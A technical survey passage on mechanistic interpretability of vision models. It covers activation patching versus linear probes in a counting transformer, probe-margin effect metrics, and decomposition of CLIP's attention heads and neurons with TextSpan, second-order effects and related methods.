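| CLS token | One-object run | Two-object run | 2 to 1 | Final |

The results for B are what one would expect if early tokens describe only their own patch of the image, because copying in an object then adds one to the count. The results for A are stranger, because A is in both images and the intervention replaces a square with the same square. But by the middle layers, attention has mixed information from other tokens into A's activation, so it differs depending on whether B is in the image, and that difference is enough to flip the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret activations that restore an answer by themselves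 as a complete cross-section of the circuit. Under that interpretation, A's middle-layer token would carry all the information the model needs to distinguish two objects from one.

With more objects, the patches were less accurate. In one pair, the clean image had a bar and three squares and the corrupted image had only the bar. Copying the bar's activation from the clean run raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), but had no effect from layer 9 on. Also copying one square's activation raised the answer to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but copying two squares' activations with the bar's never restored the full count of 4. Middle-layer object tokens thus push the answer towards the count in their source image without reliably carrying that count. Huang and Chang sensibly reported the predicted number here, because the logit for "four" minus the logit for "one" might not show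 that the model now answers "two".

### Where the probes found the count

Huang and Chang trained separate linear classifiers as probes to predict the total count from each image's CLS token, from one random object token and from one random background token.

| Layers | Object token: probe accuracy | Object token: patching | CLS token: probe accuracy | CLS token: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low | Flips the answer if it adds or removes an object | Low | No flip |
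| Middle | Rising, but below 90% | Flips the answer even if the object is in both images | Above 90% | No flip |
| Final | Above 90% | No flip | Above 90% | Flips the answer |

Someone with only the probes would conclude that object tokens matter most in the final layers, where patching them has no effect. They would also conclude that the CLS token determines the answer in the middle layers, several layers before it actually does.

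Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation based on how attention moves the count between tokens. In the middle layers, attention may read from the object tokens, which would explain why patching them works although they hold only weak traces of the total. The CLS token already holds a good estimate at that stage, but attention is still writing to it, so a patched value doesn't last. By the final layers, the object and background tokens all hold the count, but attention no longer passes it to the CLS token. Huang and Chang did not test individual attention heads.

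Part of the final-layer result follows from the architecture, because after the last attention step no patch token can affect the class head. Redundancy may also explain the result in the layers just before that. If nearly every token holds the count, replacing one object's token leaves the original count in many others, and the CLS token might still draw on them. Patching all the patch tokens at once would test this.

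The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one checkpoint of one model, tested on one synthetic task with 20 image pairs, and it includes no rates for how often each flip occurred. If the probes used the same split as the model, they had 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers, so their low accuracy in the middle layers may come partly from too little data rather than from missing information.

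### Corrupting the readable positions

Another test is to corrupt the activations at positions where a probe works well and see whether the model's answers get worse. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* with vision-language models, in which an image encoder feeds a language model that answers questions. Their images are simple diagrams of coloured shapes (nodes) connected by arrows (edges). They trained probes on every image position. Wherever a probe beat chance, they replaced the activations with the average over all images and positions. As a control, they replaced the activations at the same number of random positions.

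For Qwen3-VL 8B, the extra loss of accuracy compared with the random positions, in percentage points, was as follows.

| Question about | Encoder, layer 14 | Encoder, layer 27 | Language model, layer 0 | Language model, layer 18 | Language model, layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a node | 46.7 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Colour of an edge | 4.8 | 32.9 | 28.8 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Number of nodes labelled A | 24.4 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
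| Number of edges | 14.9 | 21.7 | 21.2 | 20.9 | −0.1 |

The readable positions often matter in the encoder, but not at layer 35 of the language model, even though probes work about as well there as in earlier layers. This resembles the result for the final-layer object tokens in the counting model.

Probes for the number of edges beat chance at all positions in most layers, so the targeted and random conditions both replaced the whole image and the difference between them was exactly zero. Yoshida and colleagues therefore got the edge-count figures above by replacing only the half of the positions with the highest probe accuracy. Questions about the direction of an arrow were not useful for this test because the model answered only 53.9% of them correctly, with chance at 50%, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

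These drops are weaker evidence than they look for the claim that the model uses what the probe found. The intervention erases everything at a position, including information that the probe ignores. For questions about a single node, the best positions cluster around that node, while random positions mostly fall on the background. Erasing the best positions might therefore hurt the model's performance simply because it removes the node.

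In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to count black stones on images of Go boards, and trained a probe to detect whether a given patch contains a black stone. They predicted that if the model counts the same stones that the probe detects, hiding k of them from attention should lower the answer by exactly k. The answer fell by exactly k almost every time for k up to 4, and in about three-quarters of cases for k = 5.

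The same model also encodes information that a probe can read but the model does not use. It was trained on images with at most 49 stones, and its accuracy dropped to zero on images with more. Yet adding up the probe's detections still gave the right total for boards with up to 120 stones. A probe can therefore reliably indicate what a model uses on some inputs but not on others.

### The probe margin as an effect metric

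So far, the probes have only measured what is readable at a site in an unmodified run. A probe can also serve as the effect metric:

1. Train a probe on unmodified activations at some layer, and freeze it.
2. Patch or ablate a component at an earlier layer and let the model run on.
3. Compute the probe's margin, (w1 − w2) · h, where h is the activation at the probe's layer, w1 is the probe's weight vector for the class of interest and w2 the one for its rival.

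The effect of a patch is the change in the margin:

effect = (w1 − w2) · (h_patched − h_corrupted)

The algebra is the same as for a logit difference, but the weights come from the researcher's training data instead of the model's class head. The metric can therefore be used on models that have no class head. For example, *DAVE* (2026) computes heat maps for a frozen DINO model from a probe trained on ImageNet labels.

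The patch has to come before the probe's layer. If we patch the activation that the probe takes as input, the margin returns to its clean value by construction, and the normalised effect is 1 even if the model ignores that token. The documentation of *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, gives a suitable example, which intervenes at layer 8 and collects activations for a probe at layer 10.

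Huang and Chang did not score their patches this way, but their results suggest that if we patched the CLS token in a middle layer and applied a CLS probe one layer later, much of the patched count would probably still be there. The probe's margin would therefore move a lot, while the class head's prediction would not flip.

Two studies of language models measured this kind of disagreement directly. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which learned features contribute to a probe's score and which to the next token's logit, then ablated each group. These are their results for a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B.

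| Features ablated | Probe score | Prompts whose next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those that contribute only to the probe | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those that contribute only to the token | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those that contribute to both | 36.5 | 38% |

The separation is less clear in other cases. For a truthfulness probe on the same model, ablating the probe-only features changed the next token in 25% of cases. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the same kind of ablation barely changed the truthfulness score.

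Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar comparison on a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They ablated features that align with the probe and also affect the model's answer, and compared them with the same number of features that only align with the probe. Ablating the shared features changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for the probe-only features and 1% for random ones. But ablating the probe-only features moved the probe's margin more, with a relative shift of 0.24 compared with 0.05 for the shared ones.

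The probe margin is still a reasonable metric for how a representation forms. Palit and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a toxic quotation and still continue with a harmless word, so a metric based on the next token would miss the recognition. But to support a claim about what determines the model's answer, the metric has to measure the answer itself.

### How the choice of probe decides the result

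Even when the question is about representations, the result depends on which probe we train. Suppose two features of an activation always occur together in the training data, so h is (1, 1) when the property is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. Below, we describe each probe by its margin weights, w1 − w2.

| Probe weights | Margin if absent | Margin if present | Effect of a component that writes (1, 0) | Effect of a component that writes (0, 1) |
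|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

With a threshold halfway between the two margins, all three probes classify every example correctly. But the component that writes (0, 1) is irrelevant according to the probe with weights (1, 0), helpful according to (1, 1) and harmful according to (2, −1). Dividing by the gap between present and absent gives scores of 0, 0.5 and −1, so the results still conflict after normalising.

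Held-out accuracy also cannot show which of the two features the probe relies on, because they occur together in held-out images too. An intervention can separate them and produce the activation (0, 1), which was absent from the probe's training data. The probe's output then depends on weights that the training labels did not determine.

The fitting procedure then makes the choice. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that predict a number by linear regression. If we describe activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance, the weight on each direction is

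weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Without the penalty, a direction with almost no variance can dominate the probe. For example, a direction with variance 100 and covariance 5 gets a weight of 0.05, while one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.0495 and 0.001.

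Emneby and colleagues tested the effect on Llama-2-7B with probes for people's birth years. They replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's. The unpenalised probe fitted the data best, with an error of 0.067 against 0.251 for the ridge probe. But swapping along its direction gave a model error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while swapping along the ridge probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1. The bad probe could be identified here by testing it on held-out data. This check failed in a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences, where the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet steering with it had almost no effect.

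A ridge penalty doesn't guarantee the right direction. In the two-feature example, it favours equal weights, which would be wrong for a model that uses only the first feature. The theory also covers only regression, and counting probes like Huang and Chang's are classifiers.

The effect a probe measures also depends on the labels used to train it. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained some probes to predict the true number of objects and others to predict the number that a vision-language model would give. The two kinds of probe used directions that only partly overlapped. For a model that miscounts, the two sets of labels define two different effect metrics. The model in Huang and Chang's experiment was always right, so they didn't have to choose between them.

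### Safeguards

To check whether a probe is memorising, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict it. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slightly better result is much weaker evidence about the representation.

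Images have no words to relabel, but one could assign a random count to each position on the patch grid and train a probe to predict it from the object token there. High accuracy would show that the probe can learn an arbitrary count for each position. Selectivity still measures only what a probe can read from the tokens, not whether the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered linguistic properties about equally well whether or not the model's task required them.

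The training data can also rule out some wrong probes. In pilot runs, Yoshida and colleagues found probes that scored 100% on "what colour is node A?" by reporting the colour of whatever node was in the patch. They removed this shortcut by adding diagrams without a node A and an extra label for "absent". The equivalent in the two-feature example would be to add images with one feature but not the other.

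Using several probes shows how much a result depends on one set of weights. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) checks interventions with separate validation probes and finds the same ranking of methods with linear probes as with small neural networks. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) recommends training a new probe after an ablation. If a property is stored twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy, deleting that copy ruins the probe's score but leaves the property fully readable from the second. In every case Jiang tested, deleting the old probe's direction still allowed a new probe to regain the original accuracy.

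This also weakens some negative results. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that removing the directions that encode nesting depth had almost no effect on a small model, and concluded that the model doesn't rely on them. If a new probe can still recover depth after the removal, the result isn't evidence that the model doesn't need depth. When Jiang deleted directions repeatedly until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces of the same size.

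The most informative check is whether the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour. El-Shangiti and colleagues subtracted the probe weights for the model's wrong answer from those for the true count, the same difference that defines a probe margin, and added a multiple of the result to the activation. Accuracy rose on all four of their synthetic datasets over a broad range of strengths, while random directions lowered it. Emneby and colleagues use this check during training. They fit probes with many penalty strengths and keep the one whose direction changes the model's output most closely to the way predicted, even if another probe is more accurate.

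## CLIP's attention heads and neurons, scored against text

A probe takes its direction from labelled examples, but with CLIP a sentence is enough, because the text encoder turns it into a vector in the same space as the image vectors. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used such vectors to score attention heads, and concluded that CLIP's MLP layers have almost no direct effect on the output. A year later, the same researchers measured the MLPs' influence through later layers and found that it was large.

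### Splitting the image vector

CLIP's vision transformer multiplies the final CLS state by a projection matrix P to get the image vector v. Since the CLS state is a running sum, so is v:

v = P z⁰ + Σ_l P a_l + Σ_l P m_l

Here z⁰ is the initial CLS embedding, and a_l and m_l are what the attention and the MLP of layer l add to the CLS token. The attention terms split further, because each head computes a weighted sum over tokens. If head h of layer l gives token i an attention weight α_i, and W is the matrix that the head applies to the token's state z_i, the contribution of that token through that head is

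c(i, l, h) = α_i P W z_i

Adding these terms over all tokens gives the contribution of one head, and adding them over all layers and heads gives the contribution of one image position. ViT-L-14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 tokens, so it has 98,688 attention terms per image. Each term is a vector in the space that images share with text.

The sum needs a correction because P comes after a layer normalisation. Gandelsman and colleagues take the mean and standard deviation from the unaltered run, which makes the normalisation a fixed linear step, and fold the scaling into P. They divide the leftover constant equally among the attention terms, so every head receives the same extra vector and the order of the heads doesn't change.

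### From a dot product to a score

A component's score against a description is the dot product of its contribution c with the description's text vector t. Dot products are additive, so the scores of all components sum to v · t.

CLIP compares an image vector v with a text vector t by cosine similarity, v · t / (|v| |t|). This is not additive across components because the length of v depends on all of them. Suppose component A writes (3, 0), component B writes (0, 4), and the text vector is (1, 0). The image vector is then (3, 4), with a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.6. Removing A lowers the cosine to 0, and removing B raises it to 1 even though B's dot product with the text vector is zero. Subtracting each result from the original 0.6 gives effects of 0.6 and −0.4, which add up to 0.2 instead of 0.6. We can restore additivity by dividing every dot product by the length of v in the unaltered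 run, but the resulting scores don't predict how an ablation changes the cosine.

The length matters less when we compare two prompts. To classify an image, CLIP puts each class name into a template such as "An image of a {class}" and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine with the image vector. The length of v is the same for every class, so it can't change the winner. If t1 and t2 are the vectors for "tabby" and "collie", scaled to length 1, CLIP prefers tabby exactly when v · (t1 − t2) is positive. A component's score for that choice is

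c · (t1 − t2)

This is the formula for a direct effect on a logit difference, with text vectors in place of class weights, and it has the same advantage over a single score. Suppose t1 is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and t2 is (0.8, 0, 0.6), so the two prompts' vectors share their largest component.

| Component writes | Score on t1 | Score on t2 | Score on t1 − t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
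| (0, 0, −2) | 0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |

The first component raises the scores for both prompts equally, so it doesn't favor tabby over collie. The third favors tabby by lowering the collie score. Measuring only the tabby score makes the first component look the most important and the third look irrelevant.

The vectors of real prompts share a direction. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate cone-shaped regions of the space, which researchers call the modality gap. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) therefore subtracts the average image vector from everything on the image side and the average text vector from everything on the text side. Subtracting the average text vector works like centring a logit, and it has the same weakness when a component acts mainly on one rival. Subtracting one prompt's vector from another's cancels the shared part without computing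 averages, but the two prompts should differ only in the property of interest. For example, subtracting "a drawing of a collie" from "a photo of a tabby" gives a score that also depends on whether the image is a photograph.

Computing the same scores for each image position produces a heat map. Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map over all ImageNet class prompts, then marked every position above a threshold as part of the object. On 4,276 images with hand-drawn outlines, this classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for Grad-CAM, the best of the earlier methods on that measure. They also subtracted one prompt's map from another's to find the regions that match one description better than the other. *TraceCLIP* (2026) reuses the per-token terms as features of individual patches and compares them directly with text.

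### The 2023 verdict on layers

To decide which layers to analyze this way, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced direct contributions to the image vector with their dataset averages (mean-ablation) and left the rest of the run unchanged. They measured the effect by accuracy on ImageNet. The following result is from mean-ablating the direct effects of all the MLPs at once.

| Model | Original accuracy, % | Accuracy without MLP direct effects, % | Drop, points |
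|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 3.18 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 1.13 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 1.65 |

They could also replace the direct effects of every attention layer except the last four with their averages without losing much accuracy, while doing the same to the last four reduced it drastically. They concluded that the late attention layers construct most of CLIP's image representation, and left the MLPs out of the rest of the study.

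Mean-ablation measures only what varies between images. An MLP that pushed every image towards "tabby" by the same amount would have a large score on the prompt difference, but replacing its output with its average over images would change nothing. The small drops in the table therefore show that what the MLPs write to the CLS token varies little between images, or at least that the variation rarely changes the answer.

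### TextSpan

A dot product requires a description to start with. To find descriptions that suit a head, Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan. Its candidates were 3,498 sentences, written mostly by ChatGPT, such as "Image with a red color" and "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea". For each head, TextSpan does the following:

1. Run the model on many images and store the head's contribution to each image vector.
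2. Encode the candidate sentences and project their vectors onto the space that the head's contributions span.
3. Take the dot product of every sentence with every contribution, and choose the sentence whose dot products vary most across images.
4. Remove the chosen direction from all the contributions and from all the other sentence vectors.
5. Return to step 3 until the list has the desired length.

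Step 4 keeps near-synonyms from filling the list. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the candidates are "red" (1, 0), "crimson" (0.8, 0.6) and "striped" (0, 1).

| Candidate | Variance in the first round | Variance in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | Already chosen |
| Crimson | 6.12 | 0.36 |
| Striped | 1 | 1 |

Without the removal, "crimson" would come second, although most of what it describes is already covered by "red".

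*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) identifies TextSpan as a slightly modified form of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing method that approximates many signals at once with a few entries from a fixed dictionary. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, use the standard form on models that generate text. The standard form picks the entry with the largest total absolute correlation and refits all the weights after each choice, whereas TextSpan picks by variance.

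Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L-14. Some heads had an obvious theme. The top descriptions for head 1 of layer 22 were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and head 10 of layer 23 had descriptions about the number of objects. Others had no obvious theme, such as head 4 of layer 21, whose descriptions include dogs, a bridge, the letter R and dramatic skies. A head like this may have no single role, may share one with other heads, or may respond to something that no candidate sentence describes.

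To check whether the lists capture most of what matters for classification, they projected every late head's contribution onto its own 60 descriptions and replaced all the other terms with their averages. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%. Accuracy was lower when they used common words or random directions instead of the ChatGPT sentences.

TextSpan labels a head but doesn't measure how much the head matters for any particular choice. Variance has no sign, and a head's output may vary a great deal along "a photo with the letter V" without affecting whether CLIP classifies an image as a tabby or a collie. We still need c · (t1 − t2) to measure that effect.

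### Testing the labels by ablation

A head's label is more convincing if it correctly predicts what happens when we remove the head. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP often misclassifies waterbirds on land, presumably because it relies on the background. They replaced the direct contributions of all heads they had labelled as tracking location with their averages. In ViT-L-14, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads reached 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The gain from replacing the location heads' contributions was much smaller in ViT-H-14, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

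Gentile and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test with zeros instead of averages. They got 68.0% with the TextSpan heads and 70.6% with their own method, SITH. Unlike TextSpan, SITH finds directions without image activations, so the directions don't depend on which images are used. It factorises each head's matrix W into singular vectors, which are the directions the head can write to, ordered by how strongly the head amplifies its input along them. It then describes each direction as a combination of a few concepts, which gives more detail than describing the whole head. SITH still uses an average over a large image dataset to correct for the modality gap.

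The two methods agree on some heads, which is reassuring because TextSpan works from activations and SITH from weights. TextSpan's descriptions for head 7 of layer 22 are mostly about seasons, and SITH describes that head's strongest direction with "late december" and "winterwear". For head 4 of layer 20, TextSpan lists "Image with a pair of subjects", and SITH's description of one direction includes "two girls" and "two combatants".

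Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, tested whether heads with coherent labels matter more. ChatGPT gave each head a concept label based on the head's top five TextSpan descriptions, and three language models judged which descriptions fit the label. A head scored one point for each description that all three judged to fit. Madasu and colleagues then set the attention weights of selected heads to zero and ran the rest of the model with that change, which measures a total effect.

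| Model and dataset | Original accuracy, % | Without heads scoring 5 | Without heads scoring 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B-16, CIFAR-100 | 68.22 | 51.70 | 65.38 |
| OpenAI ViT-B-16, Country-211 | 22.81 | 10.72 | 21.79 |
| OpenAI ViT-L-14, CIFAR-100 | 78.28 | 75.66 | 77.55 |
| LAION ViT-B-16, CIFAR-10 | 82.82 | 78.91 | 75.38 |
| LAION ViT-L-14, Oxford-Pets | 54.10 | 56.12 | 57.16 |

Removing the coherent heads usually did more damage, including when compared with removing the same number of random other heads. But in the fourth row the incoherent heads mattered more, and in the last row removing either group improved accuracy. A head can be important even if five sentences don't describe its role well. Madasu and colleagues attribute the smaller differences in larger models to redundancy. Redundancy would also make a head's total effect understate its contribution.

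### Following neurons through later heads

The 2023 ablation of the MLPs left out whatever they write to the patch tokens, because those tokens have no direct effect on the output. In a model like ViT-B-32, patch tokens occupy 49 of the 50 token positions, and the information written there can still reach the image vector through later attention heads.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured this missing route. They define a neuron's second-order effect as the part of its influence that passes through later attention heads and from there directly to the output. Suppose neuron n has activation p_i on token i and output weights w, so it adds p_i w to that token's state. A later head gives the token an attention weight α_i and applies its matrix W. Ignoring normalisation, the contribution to the image vector through all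 later heads is

φ_n = Σ_heads Σ_i (p_i α_i) × (P W w)

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a vector that depends only on the model's weights. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on one patch, a later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.3, and P W w scores 0.5 on t1 − t2, then the neuron adds 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the prompt difference by this route, even though its direct effect is zero.

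Gandelsman and colleagues compared the second-order effect with the total effect, which they call the indirect effect, for all the neurons in layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B-32. To measure the second-order effect, they replaced every second-order contribution with its average. To measure the total effect, they replaced the neurons' activations with averages and recomputed everything after them.

| Effect averaged away | ImageNet accuracy afterwards, % | Variance explained by one direction, % |
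|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6 | 48.2 |
| Total | 52.3 | 11.0 |

The second-order ablation lowered accuracy by 22.7 points. Layers 8 to 10 had the largest second-order effects, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In ViT-L-14, the largest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers.

The later result is consistent with the 2023 measurements, because MLPs can write almost nothing useful to the CLS token and still supply much of what the late heads collect from the patches. But it refutes the natural reading of those measurements, that CLIP's MLPs are unimportant. Measuring only direct effects attributes information entirely to the heads even when the MLPs may have produced it.

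Second-order effects are also rare. Gandelsman and colleagues report that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Accuracy barely changed when they kept each neuron's effect only on the images where it was largest and replaced it with its mean on the rest. Accuracy fell significantly when they replaced the effect on only the 100 images where it was largest. An average over a dataset can therefore hide a neuron's role. A neuron that adds 3 to a prompt difference on 1% of images has an average effect of 0.03, less than one that adds 0.1 to every image.

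They selected the images by the length of φ_n. This length has no sign and does not depend on any prompt. On an image where two classes are nearly tied, a short contribution might still determine the predicted class.

### Self-repair

Removing the whole activation did less damage than removing one of its routes. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, the compensation by later components that McGrath and colleagues had measured in a language model. They also point out that many neurons encode the same concept, so others can make up for a missing one. But the layer 9 experiment ablated every neuron in the layer at once, so any compensation there had to come from other layers.

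Self-repair is better understood in language models. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary, where three heads copy the correct name to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 normally suppress that name. Ablating the three copying heads left them less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Some backup heads normally pay less attention to a name that an earlier head has copied, so they paid more attention to it after the ablation. Self-repair can therefore involve either replacing the missing signal or opposing it less.

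Self-repair is also incomplete. Rushing and Nanda measured it on a million tokens in Pythia-1B, another language model, and found many heads whose ablation still left a small but noticeable change in the logits. Heads in the last layer showed self-repair too, although no attention or MLP layer follows them, because the final normalisation can rescale what remains. Rescaling probably explains little of the gap in CLIP, because accuracy depends on which prompt scores highest, and rescaling the image vector doesn't change that.

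Self-repair is a plausible explanation for CLIP, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The second-order ablation holds all attention weights and later activations at their original values, so it can remove a signal while keeping a later component's output that counteracts it. That combination may never occur in the running model, and some of the fall to 29.6% may come from this mismatch. Separating the two explanations would require recording how every later component's direct effect changes after the layer 9 neurons are ablated, as *Copy Suppression* does for GPT-2.

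### Importance or potential?

One objection to second-order effects is that they measure how much a neuron could contribute to the output instead of how much the output depends on it. For example, three neurons might affect a prompt difference on one image in different ways. Neuron A adds 3 through the later heads, but if we ablate it, a backup adds 2 in its place. Neuron B adds 2 and has no backup. Neuron C is inactive on this image but would add 5 if it were active.

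| Neuron | Would send if active | Second-order effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The second-order effect includes the neuron's actual activation and the attention it actually receives from later heads, so Neuron C scores zero. An analysis of weights alone, such as SITH, measures only potential effects. It finds directions a head can write to, but not how often the head writes to them when processing images.

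But the second-order effect also doesn't measure how much the model depends on a neuron. It ranks A above B, although removing B would have a larger effect. The total effect is by definition the right measure for predicting the result of deleting a neuron, but A's total effect of 1 is misleading about what A contributes to an answer. Its second-order effect of 3 is informative about that contribution.

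A path-specific score can also be too low. The second-order effect that Gandelsman and colleagues measured leaves out a neuron's influence on other neurons and on the queries and keys that determine attention weights. A neuron that mainly directs a later head's attention to the cat's face could therefore be essential but have a tiny second-order effect. Interventions on the running model include all these paths. For example, Basile and colleagues note that flipping the sign of a head's output changes both what the head adds directly and what later layers receive.

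Images made to fool the unmodified model are the best evidence that second-order effects capture something real. For two classes such as dog and deer, Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose main directions had the largest absolute dot products with the difference between the two class prompts. They decomposed those directions into common words and asked a language model to write image descriptions that included a dog and the words that favoured deer. An image generator then turned the descriptions into pictures.

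| Intended mistake | Fooled CLIP, second-order directions | Fooled CLIP, total-effect directions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog taken for deer | 22.7 of 100 | 6.3 of 100 |
| Bird taken for frog | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Ship taken for automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship taken for truck | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Horse taken for automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 |

These are averages over three runs, and the difference in the last row is within the spread between runs. The second-order directions still did better on every task. The test is informative because CLIP runs normally on the finished images, with nothing held fixed, but it doesn't show that second-order effects rank neurons correctly. The procedure describes each neuron by a single direction, which explains 48.2% of the variance in its second-order effect but only 11.0% in its total effect. The total-effect version may have failed because one direction summarizes the total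 effect poorly.

### Pairs of neurons and heads in ResNet-based CLIP

A neuron's second-order effect adds together everything it sends through different heads, even if the heads use it for different purposes. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, separate these routes. They study versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a convolutional network, in which the last convolutional layer feeds a single attention layer that produces the image vector. Earlier layers don't split into a sum because a non-linear function follows each addition. The last step does:

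v = Σ_n Σ_h Σ_i α_i(h) × z(i, n) × W_n(h)

Here z(i, n) is the activation of neuron n at position i, and W_n(h) is the row of head h's matrix for that neuron. If we sum only over positions, we get the contribution of one neuron through one head, which we can score against text like any other term.

These pairs are simpler than whole neurons. Bu and Gandelsman replaced each contribution with its best approximation along a single direction plus a constant. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7% with pairs but fell to 66.9% with whole neurons, and even using four directions per neuron raised it only to 70.0%. A small share of the pairs also accounts for most of the output. Keeping the top 20% and averaging the rest reduced accuracy by about 5%.

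One neuron had its largest effects on pictures of butterflies, while its pairing with head 21 had its largest effects on pictures of butterfly clothing. The researchers found this narrower concept by looking at images. It was not evident from comparisons with text, where the pair's direction had a much higher cosine similarity with "butterfly" than with "butterfly clothing". Many pairs still mix unrelated concepts.

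This architecture allows an indirect check on the self-repair explanation, because no layer follows the attention layer to compensate for an ablated neuron. When Bu and Gandelsman kept only the top neurons, averaging the activations of the others reduced accuracy more than averaging only their contributions to the output. In the vision transformer, the opposite was true: ablating the activations did less damage. We would expect this reversal if later layers did the repair, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter. In the ResNet, changing the activations also changes the attention weights, which may account for the additional loss.

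### Seeing a goose and reading "goose"

Text scores have another limitation when the image contains text. If someone pastes the word "Goose" onto a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a goose. A head that responds to the written word and a head that responds to the bird's appearance can both push the image embedding towards the prompt "a photo of a goose". The prompt difference between goose and cat correctly measures how much each head contributes to the mistake, but it doesn't show whether a head responds to the word or to the bird.

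Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, distinguish responses to objects from responses to printed words without using text descriptions. They train a sparse dictionary for each head and collect the images that activate each learned feature. If a feature responds to an object, its images should look alike, so the cosine similarity between their CLIP image vectors should be high. If it responds to a printed word, the images may have little else in common. The average similarity therefore gives a first indication of what a head does.

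For a second indication, they paste text at known positions and ask which tokens support a feature. Let a_j be the attention weight on token j, g_j the support that token j offers the feature, and b = Σ_j a_j g_j the total. The gradient of b with respect to the attention score s_j, before softmax, is

∂b/∂s_j = a_j (g_j − b)

The gradient is positive for tokens that offer more support than the weighted average. A head is probably a reading head if the tokens under the pasted text account for most of the positive gradient. The gradient covers part of what the second-order effect leaves out, since it estimates what would happen if the attention changed.

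Liu and colleagues then tested the selected heads by moving their attention from the patches to the CLS token. Across five CLIP models and four benchmarks of misleading text, accuracy improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 1%. They reduced that drop by intervening only when a head's contribution to the CLS token was unusually large compared with its contribution on images without text.

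## Steering CLIP features, scored over a list of words

A prompt difference scores one choice that the researcher picks in advance, such as tabby versus collie. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, wanted to score thousands of learned features without deciding beforehand what each one might affect. They gave CLIP a list of 5,000 words as a substitute for a language model's vocabulary.

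The features come from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Each direction is a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation. For each layer of CLIP's ViT-B-32, the autoencoder turns a residual-stream vector of 768 numbers into activations for 49,152 features.

### The steerability score

The method has four steps:

1. Encode every word in the list with CLIP's text encoder.
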